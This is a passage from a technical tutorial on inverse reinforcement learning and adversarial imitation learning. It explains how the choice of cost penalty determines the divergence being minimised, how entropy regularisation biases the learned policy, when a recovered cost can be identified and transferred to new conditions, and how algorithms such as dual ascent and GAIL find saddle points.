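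For step 3, Ho and Ermon cite a theorem from Millar's 1983 lectures on statistical theory. Sion's 1958 minimax theorem also suffices. It requires two convex sets, at least one of them compact, and a function that is convex and lower semicontinuous in one variable and concave and upper semicontinuous in the other. L meets the conditions on the function if ψ is convex and closed. Because D is compact, the set of costs can be unbounded.

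No step requires ρ_E to satisfy the flow constraints, so we can replace ρ_E with the estimate ρ̂. This makes the proposition useful for real demonstrations.

The proof assumes that c̃ exists. With a constant penalty, it does not exist if the estimate is infeasible or if the expert never takes some action in a state it visits. A closed penalty that is finite for some cost and grows faster than linearly guarantees existence. For any fixed table, L without the penalty grows at most linearly in the cost, so the penalty makes very large costs score badly. According to *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), the recovered cost is also unique if the penalty is strongly convex.

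### Restricting the class of costs

Suppose ψ is 0 for costs in some class C and infinite for all others. The conjugate is then the largest cost difference within the class:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c in C of ( E_π[c] − E_π_E[c] ).

If C contains −c whenever it contains c, this quantity is an integral probability metric. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes the problem as a game between the learner and a discriminator, which picks the function in C that best separates the learner from the expert. Swamy presents this as an alternative to choosing a single divergence in advance.

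Earlier apprenticeship methods fit this form. Abbeel and Ng used costs that are weighted sums of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. The largest cost difference is then the Euclidean distance between the learner's feature totals and the expert's. Syed and Schapire, and later Syed and colleagues, required the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, so the largest cost difference is the learner's largest excess over the expert on any single feature. This excess is negative if the learner has lower totals than the expert on every feature, so it is not a distance.

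For example, two features in the two-state world could be the number of switches and the time spent in A. The expert's totals are 1.125 and 1.25, and a learner that chooses evenly has totals of 1 and 1.5. The Euclidean distance between these totals is about 0.28, and the learner's largest excess over the expert on either feature is 0.25.

Ho and Ermon add entropy to these methods and explain that they may fail to imitate the expert because a restricted class may contain no cost that explains the expert's behaviour. For example, if the only feature is the number of switches, every cost in the class treats the two states alike. The expert switches with probability 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B, but the learner can match the expert's 1.125 switches by switching with probability 0.5625 in both states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the class contains costs that make the expert optimal,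 the search finds exactly those costs. Otherwise, it finds a cost under which the expert is least suboptimal.

Two much larger classes of cost function need no features. The first allows every cost between −R and R. The maximising cost is then R wherever the learner visits more often than the expert, and −R wherever it visits less often. The conjugate is R times the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancy tables, which is proportional to total variation distance. This distance ignores how similar two states are. A robot whose hand is a millimetre off the expert's path has the same mismatch as one whose hand is a metre off, if neither visits any of the expert's states.

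The other class limits how fast the cost can change between nearby pairs. If the cost may change by at most K per unit of distance, the conjugate is K times the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least total work (amount moved times distance moved) needed to move one table's visits onto the other's. For two distributions each concentrated at a single point, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the distance between the points. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, recommend such measures for imitation because early in training a learner often visits states that the expert never visits. However, the best match depends on which distance is chosen. Zhu and colleagues warn that a coordinate in large units can dominate the distance unless the coordinates are rescaled.

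### Costs from a classifier

For large environments, Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows costs to vary freely but remains practical to compute. They chose

ψ_GA(c) = Σ_s,a ρ_E(s,a) [ −c(s,a) − log(1 − e^c(s,a)) ]

when every cost is negative, and infinity otherwise. Substituting this into the definition of the conjugate cancels the terms −ρ_E c, leaving

ψ_GA*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = sup over c < 0 of Σ_s,a [ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − e^c(s,a)) ].

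Now write D(s,a) = e^c(s,a), which lies between 0 and 1. (This D is a function, unlike the set of feasible tables.) The expression becomes

Σ_s,a [ ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ],

which is the log-likelihood of a classifier that assigns probability D(s,a) to the learner and 1 − D(s,a) to the expert as the source of the pair. The best classifier sets D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), so the recovered cost is log( ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E) ). Substituting it back gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence

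KL( ρ_π ‖ (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2 ) + KL( ρ_E ‖ (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2 ).

A neural network can estimate D from samples, which is the basis of generative adversarial imitation learning.

The penalty averages over the expert's data, so it puts no weight on pairs absent from that data. At these pairs the best cost rises towards 0 but cannot reach it, because the definition allows only negative costs. Strictly, no optimal cost then exists, but allowing a cost of 0 at these pairs solves the problem. The upper limit on costs keeps the cost of visiting these pairs finite, so the learner may still visit them.

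The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum whenever the two tables share no pairs. A learner one step away from the expert's states then gets the same score as one a hundred steps away. Zhu and colleagues note that the classifier can provide almost no gradient in this case.

### Other divergences

The classifier is one case of a general construction. An f-divergence is

D_f(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = Σ_s,a ρ_E(s,a) f( ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a) ),

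where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use the penalty

ψ_f(c) = Σ_s,a ρ_E(s,a) [ f*(c(s,a)) − c(s,a) ].

The terms −ρ_E c cancel as before, and the conjugate becomes the maximum over c of Σ ( ρ_π c − ρ_E f*(c) ), which is a standard expression for D_f. The maximising cost is f′(ρ_π/ρ_E), by the formula for the optimal test function in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022). The cost of each state-action pair is therefore the derivative of the divergence with respect to the learner's occupancy of that pair.

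Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), with cost 1 + log(ρ_π/ρ_E). Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward divergence, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π), with cost −ρ_E/ρ_π. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that AIRL, a widely used adversarial method, minimises the reverse divergence.

Algorithms do not always use the dual cost as their reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists −ℓe^ℓ as the reward for the forward divergence, where ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed this reward because its expected value under the learner's visits is the negative of the forward divergence. But the derivative of that expected value with respect to the learner's visit frequency for a state-action pair is e^ℓ, which is always positive and grows as the learner visits the pair less, whereas −ℓe^ℓ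 is negative for every pair that the expert visits more often than the learner. A policy update that treats this reward as fixed is therefore not a gradient step on the forward divergence.

Squared penalties lead to the chi-squared divergence. Garg and colleagues penalise the expert's average squared cost, α Σ ρ_E c². For each pair, the maximum of (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − αρ_E c² is

(ρ_π − ρ_E)² / (4αρ_E),

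and the cost is (ρ_π/ρ_E − 1)/(2α). This cost has no upper limit. If the learner visits a pair ten times as often as the expert, the cost is 4.5/α, and it approaches infinity as the expert's visits approach zero.

The chi-squared and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergences can make the dual unbounded again. Their penalties put no weight on unrecorded state-action pairs and set no upper limit on costs, so both divergences are infinite for a learner that visits such a pair. The dual is therefore unbounded if random dynamics eventually lead every policy to an unrecorded state. A smooth neural network can hide this problem by assigning moderate costs to pairs near the recorded ones, but the regularisation then comes from the network rather than from ψ.

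Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analyse a version that penalises squared costs on the learner's visits as well, with penalty (k/2) Σ (ρ_π + ρ_E)c². The cost is now

c = (1/k) (ρ_π − ρ_E)/(ρ_π + ρ_E),

which always lies between −1/k and 1/k. The conjugate is replaced by a chi-squared divergence between the expert's table and an equal mixture of the two tables, which is also bounded.

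Proposition 3.2 does not cover this case as stated, because the penalty depends on the policy. The extra term is linear in ρ_π, so the minimax theorem still applies. However, the learner's best response now minimises the expected value of c − (k/2)c², minus entropy, and running reinforcement learning on c alone would give a different policy. Garg and colleagues had already used the mixed penalty in practice to avoid instability, and Al-Hafez and colleagues add a separate estimate of the squared term to correct the policy update.

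The same choices appear in fine-tuning language models. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies self-play methods that train a model to prefer reference responses to its own earlier ones. The paper treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so there are no later states to match. In its analysis, a linear version of the self-play method SPIN corresponds to total variation distance, but SPIN does not enforce the limit on rewards that this distance requires. The paper proposes the mixed squared penalty because it keeps the optimal reward bounded.

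| Penalty on costs | Mismatch that the learner minimises | What it misses or requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero for an exact match, infinite otherwise | Has no solution for an infeasible estimate |
| Feature weights of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature totals | Misses differences that the features do not record |
| Nonnegative feature weights that sum to 1 | Largest excess on any feature | Also misses features on which the learner is below the expert, if another has a larger excess |
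| Costs between −R and R | R times the sum of absolute differences | Ignores distances between states |
| Costs that change by at most K per unit of distance | K times the Wasserstein-1 distance | Requires a suitable distance between pairs |
| Logistic penalty ψ_GA | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | Stops distinguishing between tables that do not overlap |
| ψ_f with f(t) = t log t | Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence | Infinite if the learner visits an unrecorded pair |
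| ψ_f with f(t) = −log t | Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence | Infinite if the learner never visits a recorded pair |
| Squared cost on the expert's visits | Chi-squared divergence | Infinite if the learner visits an unrecorded pair |
| Squared cost on both sets of visits | Chi-squared divergence to the mixture | Stops distinguishing between tables that do not overlap, and changes the learner's cost |

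### When the choice of divergence matters

The f-divergences in the table, total variation and Wasserstein distance all have the same minimiser if some available policy matches the expert exactly and there is no entropy term. Their minimisers differ when an exact match is impossible.

Swamy gives the example of an expert who swerves left around a tree half the time and right the other half. Suppose the learner's policy can represent only a single cluster of steering angles, such as one normal distribution. If the learner minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, it may steer between the two directions and hit the tree. The forward divergence heavily penalises giving low probability to anything the expert does, so the best single cluster covers both directions. The reverse divergence penalises actions that the expert rarely takes, so the best single cluster lies on one side of the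 tree. A policy that can represent two clusters can cover both directions without steering into the tree.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for the reverse divergence because copying any one of the expert's methods is often enough. They report that behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation often interpolate between these methods. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives another reason to use the reverse divergence, which is that it compares actions in the states the learner reaches.

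The experimental evidence for preferring one divergence over another is weaker than these arguments suggest. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method around the forward divergence to test whether the direction of the divergence explains why adversarial methods outperform behavioural cloning. They concluded that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage. Garg and colleagues compared divergences on a simulated lunar lander with one expert trajectory and ten random seeds. The Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared divergences performed similarly, and Kullback–Leibler did worse. This comparison covers only one task, and their method differs from the adversarial ones.

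### The entropy term now changes the answer

Exact matching leaves only one feasible occupancy measure, so the entropy term cannot move the policy away from the expert's. With a finite penalty on mismatch, every occupancy measure in D is feasible, and the learner can accept some mismatch in return for more entropy. The resulting policy therefore generally differs from the expert's, even when ρ_E is known exactly.

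Take a world with one state, in which the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities q = (0.9, 0.1). Let the mismatch be the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and let the entropy have weight 1. Up to the common factor 1/(1−γ), the learner chooses probabilities p to minimise

−H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) = 2 Σ p log p − Σ p log q.

The minimiser is proportional to the square root of q. The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, which normalise to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 under the induced policy. Copying the expert gives an objective of −0.325. The induced policy has a divergence of 0.092, but its greater entropy lowers the objective to −0.470.

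The dual cost leads to the same policy. Up to an additive constant, the cost of each action is log(p/q), which is log(0.75/0.9) = −0.182 for the usual action and log(0.25/0.1) = 0.916 for the rare one. The difference is 1.099, or log 3, so the soft-optimal policy takes the usual action three times as often as the rare one. Matching the expert exactly would require a difference of log 9, twice as large. If the learner copied the expert, log(p/q) would be 0 for both actions and the soft-optimal policy would be an even split, so the expert's policy cannot be part of a saddle point.

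This reasoning gives a general test for bias. At a saddle point with a perfect match, the recovered cost must make the expert soft-optimal and, because the mismatch term vanishes, must also minimise ψ. Conversely, any cost that does both forms a saddle point with the expert's table. Without a penalty, every cost minimises ψ, so any cost that makes the expert soft-optimal will do. For a restricted class, the match is exact if the class contains such a cost. For the smooth f-divergences above and an expert that takes every action, the only minimiser of ψ_f is the constant cost f′(1). If every state offers the same number of actions, a constant cost makes only the uniformly random policy soft-optimal, so the learner is biased away from any other expert.

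The following table gives the induced probability of the usual action for several mismatches, again with entropy weight 1. The chi-squared divergence here is Σ (p − q)²/q.

| Mismatch | Probability of the usual action |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.650 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | 0.713 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0.750 |
| Chi-squared | 0.829 |
| Absolute differences, costs between −1 and 1 | 0.881 |
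| Absolute differences, costs between −1.1 and 1.1 | 0.900 |

The f-divergences are flat at a perfect match, so a small departure from the expert barely increases the divergence but immediately raises entropy. Those that curve more sharply at the match allow less bias. The sum of absolute differences has a kink at the match, and its slope on either side can hold the learner at the expert's policy. Costs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, which is less than the log 9 ≈ 2.197 needed to remove the bias. A range of −1.1 to 1.1 is wide enough.

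Reducing the weight on entropy reduces the bias for the other mismatches. With weight λ and the reverse divergence, the policy is proportional to q raised to the power 1/(1+λ). The usual action then has probability 0.881 at λ = 0.1 and 0.898 at λ = 0.01. Ho and Ermon set the weight to zero in all but one of their experimental tasks. At zero weight, the mismatch alone determines the policy, but the recovered cost is no longer enough to determine it. At a perfect match, the Jensen–Shannon cost is the same for every state–action pair the expert visits, so if the expert takes every action, ordinary reinforcement learning on that cost could return any policy.

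## What the recovered cost reveals, and what survives a change of conditions

The duality argument shows that the recovered cost is one of many that induce the expert's behaviour. It may not be the cost the expert was trying to keep low, even though the name "inverse reinforcement learning" suggests that it is. If we use entropy regularisation and the expert takes every action with positive probability, we can write out all of these costs.

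### Every cost that explains the expert

The divergence formula showed that a cost is optimal exactly when its soft-optimal policy agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits. Suppose the expert visits every state. Every finite cost equals −log π_c plus a term built from its own soft value V, so an optimal cost must have the form

c(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s) + η(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) η(s′)

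for some function η of the state. The terms in η are potential shaping.

Conversely, every η gives an optimal cost. Substituting c into the soft recursion with V = η gives Q(s,a) = −log π_E(a|s) + η(s). The smoothed minimum of Q over actions is η(s) − log Σ_a π_E(a|s), which equals η(s) because the probabilities sum to 1, so V = η solves the recursion. This solution is unique when γ < 1, so the soft-optimal policy exp(V − Q) is π_E.

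Cao and colleagues published this characterisation in 2021 and also explain it by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk costs to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers. The remaining n free numbers are the values of η.

Shaping leaves the dual value unchanged. The terms it adds to the cost cancel along any run, except for η at the start, so every policy's expected cost rises by the same amount, Σ_s p₀(s)η(s). The dual value is the learner's minimum expected cost minus the expert's expected cost, so this amount cancels.

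The two-state world has four costs and two independent action probabilities, so two numbers are free. These four costs are all optimal:

| Cost | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log π_E | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Every step in A costs log 9 | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying is free | 0 | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| Gradient ascent from zero | 0.659 | −0.220 | −0.659 | 0.220 |

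The first cost penalizes two particular moves, wherever they lead, while the second penalizes being in A, whichever move is made. We can check the second cost directly. Its soft value at A is 1.622 and the expert's expected cost is 1.25 × 2.197 = 2.747, so the dual value is 1.622 − 2.747 = −1.125, the same as for −log π_E.

The last row is the cost that gradient ascent reached earlier. Each gradient is the difference between two feasible tables, and a shaping term has the same total under both, so the gradient is perpendicular to every shaping term. Gradient ascent starting from zero therefore ends at the optimal cost with the smallest sum of squares. The algorithm's starting point determines this choice, so it is not evidence of the expert's aims.

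The scale of the cost depends on the weight assumed for entropy, since doubling both the weight and the cost leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The entropy term can also reflect a driver's private reasons rather than a taste for randomness. In the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use, these reasons shift the cost of each road by a random amount each morning, and the driver takes the road with the lowest cost. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if the shifts follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, this driver has the same soft recursion and the same policy as one who values entropy with weight 1, so no record of states and actions could distinguish the two.

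The ambiguity grows if the cost may also depend on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that a maximum-causal-entropy policy then determines the cost only up to potential shaping and changes that preserve its average over next states. Suppose a bridge jams on 10% of crossings. Charging the driver 10 for a jam and nothing for a clear crossing costs the driver 1 on average. Paying the driver 80 for a jam and charging 10 for a clear crossing has the same average cost, so the driver behaves the same way under both.

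Recorded trajectories also do not constrain the costs of unreachable transitions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the characterisation to infinite state and action spaces, where the cost is again determined only up to shaping and up to arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits.

### Larger sets without entropy or with a safety limit

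With entropy regularization, we can infer from the expert's action probabilities how much worse one action is than another. Without it, an optimal policy reveals only which actions are best. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can then choose any value function, give the optimal actions the costs that fit it, and make the other actions worse by any positive amounts, without changing which actions are optimal.

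Kim and colleagues work with this larger set directly. For each demonstrator, they keep every reward under which the behaviour falls short of optimal by at most a declared amount, and then intersect the sets. The intersection always contains a constant reward, and adding a demonstrator never enlarges it. They prove that it shrinks if the new demonstrator visits enough new state-action pairs and is close enough to optimal. For example, suppose the rewards of all pairs sum to 1, earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs, and the new one spends 10% of its visits on other pairs. A declared shortfall below 0.005 is then enough to shrink the intersection.

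Even with entropy, a safety limit can hide part of the cost. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's world with one state and two actions, one of which costs 2 more, the soft-optimal policy takes the lower-cost action 88% of the time. If a rule caps the probability of that action at 75%, the expert takes it exactly 75% of the time. A learner unaware of the rule then recovers a cost difference of log 3, about 1.10, instead of 2.

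A learner that knows the rule does not recover the difference of 2 either. While the rule is in force, any difference of 1.10 or more makes the expert's behavior optimal, because the cap holds it at 75%. Without the rule, the expert moves to 88%, while a learner using a difference of 1.10 stays at 75%.

In the same world, the squared penalty on visits also does not determine the cost difference, since any difference of 1 or more fits an expert that never takes the costlier action. Suppose a toll then adds 1.5 to the cost of the cheaper action. If the true difference is 2, the other action still costs 0.5 more, and the expert takes it 25% of the time. A learner that had settled on a difference of 1 would take it 75% of the time.

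Both examples follow from one theorem. Under Slater's condition, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the optimal costs consist of the regulariser's slopes at the expert's table, with the sign reversed, plus three kinds of adjustment:

- any potential shaping
- any reduction in proportion to the safety charges of a limit that the expert exactly meets
- any increase on a pair that the expert never visits

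The demonstrations identify the cost up to shaping if the expert lies inside every limit and visits every state-action pair. Entropy regularisation ensures that an optimal expert takes every action in the states it visits, so whether the cost can be identified up to shaping depends on the regulariser as well as the demonstrations.

### Moving the cost to new dynamics

Matching the expert's visits guarantees equal expected cost only in the environment where the expert acted. Abbeel and Ng argued for inferring a cost because it might carry over to other environments. The example below keeps the first two costs from the four-cost table but changes the two-state world. Each entry is the soft-optimal probability, the same in both states, of choosing the action more likely to lead to B.

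| Change | Every step in A costs log 9 | −log π_E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Switching fails 10% of the time | 0.739 | 0.75 |
| The discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.878 | 0.75 |
| "Stay" and "switch" exchange their effects | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The cost −log π_E induces the same action probabilities under any dynamics, because its soft value is zero everywhere. Reinforcement learning on it in a new environment therefore repeats the old policy. If the expert actually dislikes A, that policy does badly in the last row. The learner makes 1.75 discounted visits to A, and its cost is 3.85, compared with 2.75 for the expert's adapted policy and 3.30 for choosing at random.

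A little algebra shows where the error comes from. Suppose the recovered cost is the true one plus shaping by η under the old dynamics P₀. Under new dynamics P, the harmless shaping term would contain P instead. The difference between the two,

γ Σ_s′ ( P(s′|s,a) − P₀(s′|s,a) ) η(s′),

stays in the cost as an error. It disappears for every change of dynamics only if η is constant, in which case the recovered cost differs from the true one by a constant.

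Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this into an exact condition. They say inverse reinforcement learning generalises if all the costs it could recover give the same optimal visits under the new conditions. For entropy and other strictly convex regularisers whose slopes become infinite at the boundary, they prove that it generalises to all dynamics near the original, and to all levels of the safety limits, if and only if every cost it could recover equals the true one plus a constant. Their proof finds two sets of dynamics, as close to the original as desired, such that only these costs give the same optimal visits as the true cost under both. With more than one state and no restriction on the cost, the condition always fails.

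The theorem requires exact agreement, so failing to meet its condition can be harmless. For example, when switching fails 10% of the time, the two costs in the table give probabilities that differ by only 0.011. The error is small if the dynamics change little and η does not vary much between states.

The same does not hold for costs that depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a cost can fit the old environment perfectly and still have any average value in the new one at every state-action pair where the dynamics differ. At the bridge, if jams rise from 10% to 50%, the first cost averages 5 and the second averages −35.

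### Ways to pin the cost down

One remedy is to restrict the cost to a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a rank condition that makes this sufficient. List the features as the columns of a matrix Φ, and list the shaping terms and safety charges as the columns of a matrix Ξ. The condition is

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

which means that no nonzero cost in the feature class is also a combination of shaping terms and safety charges. If the true cost belongs to the class, it is then the only one that inverse reinforcement learning can recover.

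Suppose the only feature in the two-state world is time spent in A. No shaping term is proportional to this feature, so the condition holds and the weight must be log 9. Adding time spent in B as a second feature breaks the condition, because equal weights on both features give a constant cost, which is a shaping term. The cost is still known up to a constant, which is enough for transfer.

Anyone who knows the dynamics can check the ranks before collecting any demonstrations. It is harder to establish whether the true cost belongs to the class. If the expert's real cost were −log π_E, the single feature would still fit the demonstrations perfectly, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes A. The data can reveal such a mistake only sometimes. If the cost depended only on the state, the expert would head for B equally often from A and from B, so a different pattern in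 the demonstrations would rule out a state-only cost.

Observing the expert under a second set of conditions is a better test. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same cost determine that cost up to a constant if the dynamics or discount factors differ enough. In the two-state world, any two different known discount factors are enough. If the expert heads for B with probability 0.75 at γ = 0.5 and 0.878 at γ = 0.9, the cost of log 9 in A fits both policies, but −log π_E does not. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two sets of conditions are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the cost.

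A fixed deadline can have the same effect with a single expert, because the expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches. Suppose there is no cost after the last step. If the cost depends only on time spent in A, the expert's last choice is an even split, since neither action can change the total. If the cost is −log π_E, the last choice is still 75/25. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work, which require the final cost to be known and the actions' effects on later states to vary enough.

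### Bellman errors that cancel

Some methods learn a cost only indirectly. IQ-Learn, for instance, learns the table Q(s,a) and then computes the cost from the Bellman equation, the line of the soft recursion that defines Q. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, object that occupancy matching controls only the average violation of this equation, so positive errors at some state-action pairs can cancel negative errors at others.

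Suppose the expert's true cost is log 9 per step in A. The correct Q is then 3.008 for staying in A, 1.910 for switching in A, −0.288 for staying in B and 0.811 for switching in B. Now add 1 to both entries for B. The choice in B depends only on the difference between them, so the policy stays the same and the visits still match the expert's. But the soft value of B has also risen by 1, and the Bellman equation for the true cost now fails:

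| | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expert's visits | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Product | 0 | −0.469 | 0.281 | 0.188 |

The products sum to zero. Computing a cost from the altered Q gives 2.197, 1.697, 0.5 and 1, which is another optimal cost but not the expert's. Kang's lecture note adds that the Bellman equation holds for IQ-Learn's cost by construction, because IQ-Learn defines its cost through that equation. But many other costs would do equally well, and choosing among them requires a further assumption.

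Kang and colleagues assume that the cost of one action in every state, called the anchor, is already known. This assumption comes from economics, where Magnac and Thesmar established the identification result in 2002. It gives one equation per state, which is enough to determine η. For example, if staying is known to have zero cost in the two-state world, the only optimal cost is the third row of the four-cost table. Their algorithm minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions plus the squared Bellman error at the anchor actions, without estimating the transition probabilities. They report that it matches or outperforms existing methods on a standard problem in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines.

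A wrong anchor gives a wrong cost, but the induced policy in the original environment is still the expert's.

### Why imitation can do without the true cost

A learner that only has to act in the expert's environment does not need to resolve this ambiguity. Potential shaping does not change how policies rank there, so every optimal cost works equally well. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that ambiguity is a problem only if the costs that fit the data lead to different results in the intended application. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the cost. Any Q that solves their inverse problem also reproduces the expert's actions, but so do many other Qs.

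This is a good reason not to judge an imitation algorithm by whether its cost resembles the expert's, but it is a weaker reason when the purpose is prediction. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to past behaviour may fail under a new policy. An analyst who wants to predict how drivers will respond to a new bridge needs a cost that is accurate for roads nobody has yet taken.

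### Opponents who leave the demonstrated path

With several agents, each agent is part of the others' environment, so conditions can change even when the rules and dynamics do not. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study learners that imitate a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. They use the Nash gap, the most any one player could gain by deviating, to measure how exploitable the learned policies are.

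If the experts visit every state and the learners match their state-action visits exactly, the learned policies are the same as the experts' and the gap is zero. If the experts never visit some states, an exact match can still leave a gap proportional to 1/(1−γ). Bergerault and colleagues show this by adapting a construction from Tang and colleagues.

Suppose two players each incur a cost of 1 per step on the demonstrated path. A player who leaves the path incurs 2 per step if the other player blocks the way, and nothing otherwise. The experts would block, so neither ever leaves, and the demonstrations contain no blocking. Learners can therefore match all of the experts' state visits without learning to block. If the other learner doesn't block, then at γ = 0.99 a player who leaves on the first step incurs a total discounted cost of 1, instead of 100 for staying. A single learner that matched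 the experts' visits would never reach the unvisited state, but here an opponent can take it there by leaving the path.

Matching only the states is not enough even when the experts visit all of them. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which the experts and the learners both visit each state a third of the time. Their actions differ, so the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step while the learners lose 1.

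Small errors can be just as harmful as missing states. In another of their games, the learner copies one player wrongly in a single state that the experts rarely visit. The average error in action probabilities can be arbitrarily small, yet the other player's best response may change in every state. Even when the game is fully known, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player matrix game.

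The problem becomes manageable if each expert's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. Bergerault and colleagues bound the Nash gap by 2nε/(1−γ)² for n players whose action probabilities differ from the experts' by at most ε, averaged over the experts' state visits. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20.

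## Algorithms for finding the matching policy

A saddle point consists of a cost and a policy. Algorithms for finding one differ mainly in how far they optimize the policy between updates to the cost. Classical inverse reinforcement learning finds the soft-optimal policy before each cost update, while adversarial methods alternate small updates to the policy and the cost. Other methods solve for different unknowns, such as a value function that determines both the policy and the cost.

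### Dual ascent

Dual ascent starts from any cost, such as zero, and repeats the update

c_new(s,a) = c(s,a) + α ( ρ_c(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ),

where ρ_c is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for c, and α is a step size. In each round, the learner solves the soft recursion, runs the resulting policy forward to get its visits, and moves the cost along the dual gradient.

In the two-state world with α = 1, the shortfall in the dual value falls from 0.046 after the first step to 0.012 after two rounds and 0.004 after three. By then the learner switches in A with probability 0.735 and stays in B with probability 0.711, compared with 0.75 for the expert. The dual function is concave, so the method can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

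The first step of each round is the most demanding, because it is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon's own algorithm used 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million pairs, to imitate a simulated humanoid. They describe its requirements as comparable to those of training the expert from the true cost function. If each round of dual ascent trained a policy from scratch with that many pairs, 100 rounds would take about 7.5 billion. Starting from the previous round's policy would reduce this.

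Stopping the inner training early can move the cost in the wrong direction. Suppose the cost is already −log π_E, but the learner has barely trained and still chooses actions uniformly. The difference in visits for staying in A is then 0.4375, so the update raises a cost that was already correct. This happens because the difference in visits is the dual gradient only if the policy is soft-optimal for the current cost.

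Even with an exact policy, too large a step on the cost can lower the dual value. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) prevents this by using a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The bound equals the true log-likelihood at the current cost, so any cost that raises the bound also raises the log-likelihood. The guarantee assumes exact policy optimisation, so the compute-heavy inner problem remains.

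### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's algorithm does not solve either side fully. It uses one neural network for the policy π_θ and another for a classifier D_w(s,a), which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner instead of the expert. The algorithm looks for a saddle point of the classifier's log-likelihood minus λH(π), where λ is the weight on causal entropy. Starting from initial weights θ and w, it repeats four steps:

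1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on w that raises log D on the learner's pairs and log(1 − D) on the expert's.
3. Treat log D as the cost, and use the recorded trajectories to estimate Q(s,a), the expected discounted total of log D from each pair onwards.
4. Change θ to lower the expected cost, using the average of Q(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s), minus λ times the gradient of the entropy.

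The last step makes actions with a high Q less likely. It uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in the sampled states. The limit matters because the gradient estimate is noisy. The entropy gradient needs no separate method, because Ho and Ermon prove that it equals an ordinary policy gradient for the reward −log π_θ, held fixed during the step.

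The cost log D is useful only near the current policy. Suppose the learner in the two-state world chooses evenly and the classifier is perfect. The costs are then −0.35 for staying in A, −0.81 for switching in A, −1.18 for staying in B and −0.56 for switching in B. These correctly favour the expert's usual actions. But with λ = 0, fully solving the reinforcement learning problem with these costs gives a policy that always switches in A and always stays in B, whereas the expert does so only 75% of the time. Only the expert now takes the other two actions, so the next classifier gives them very large negative costs, and the next full solution swings to those actions. Small policy steps keep the learner close to the policy for which the classifier's costs are valid.

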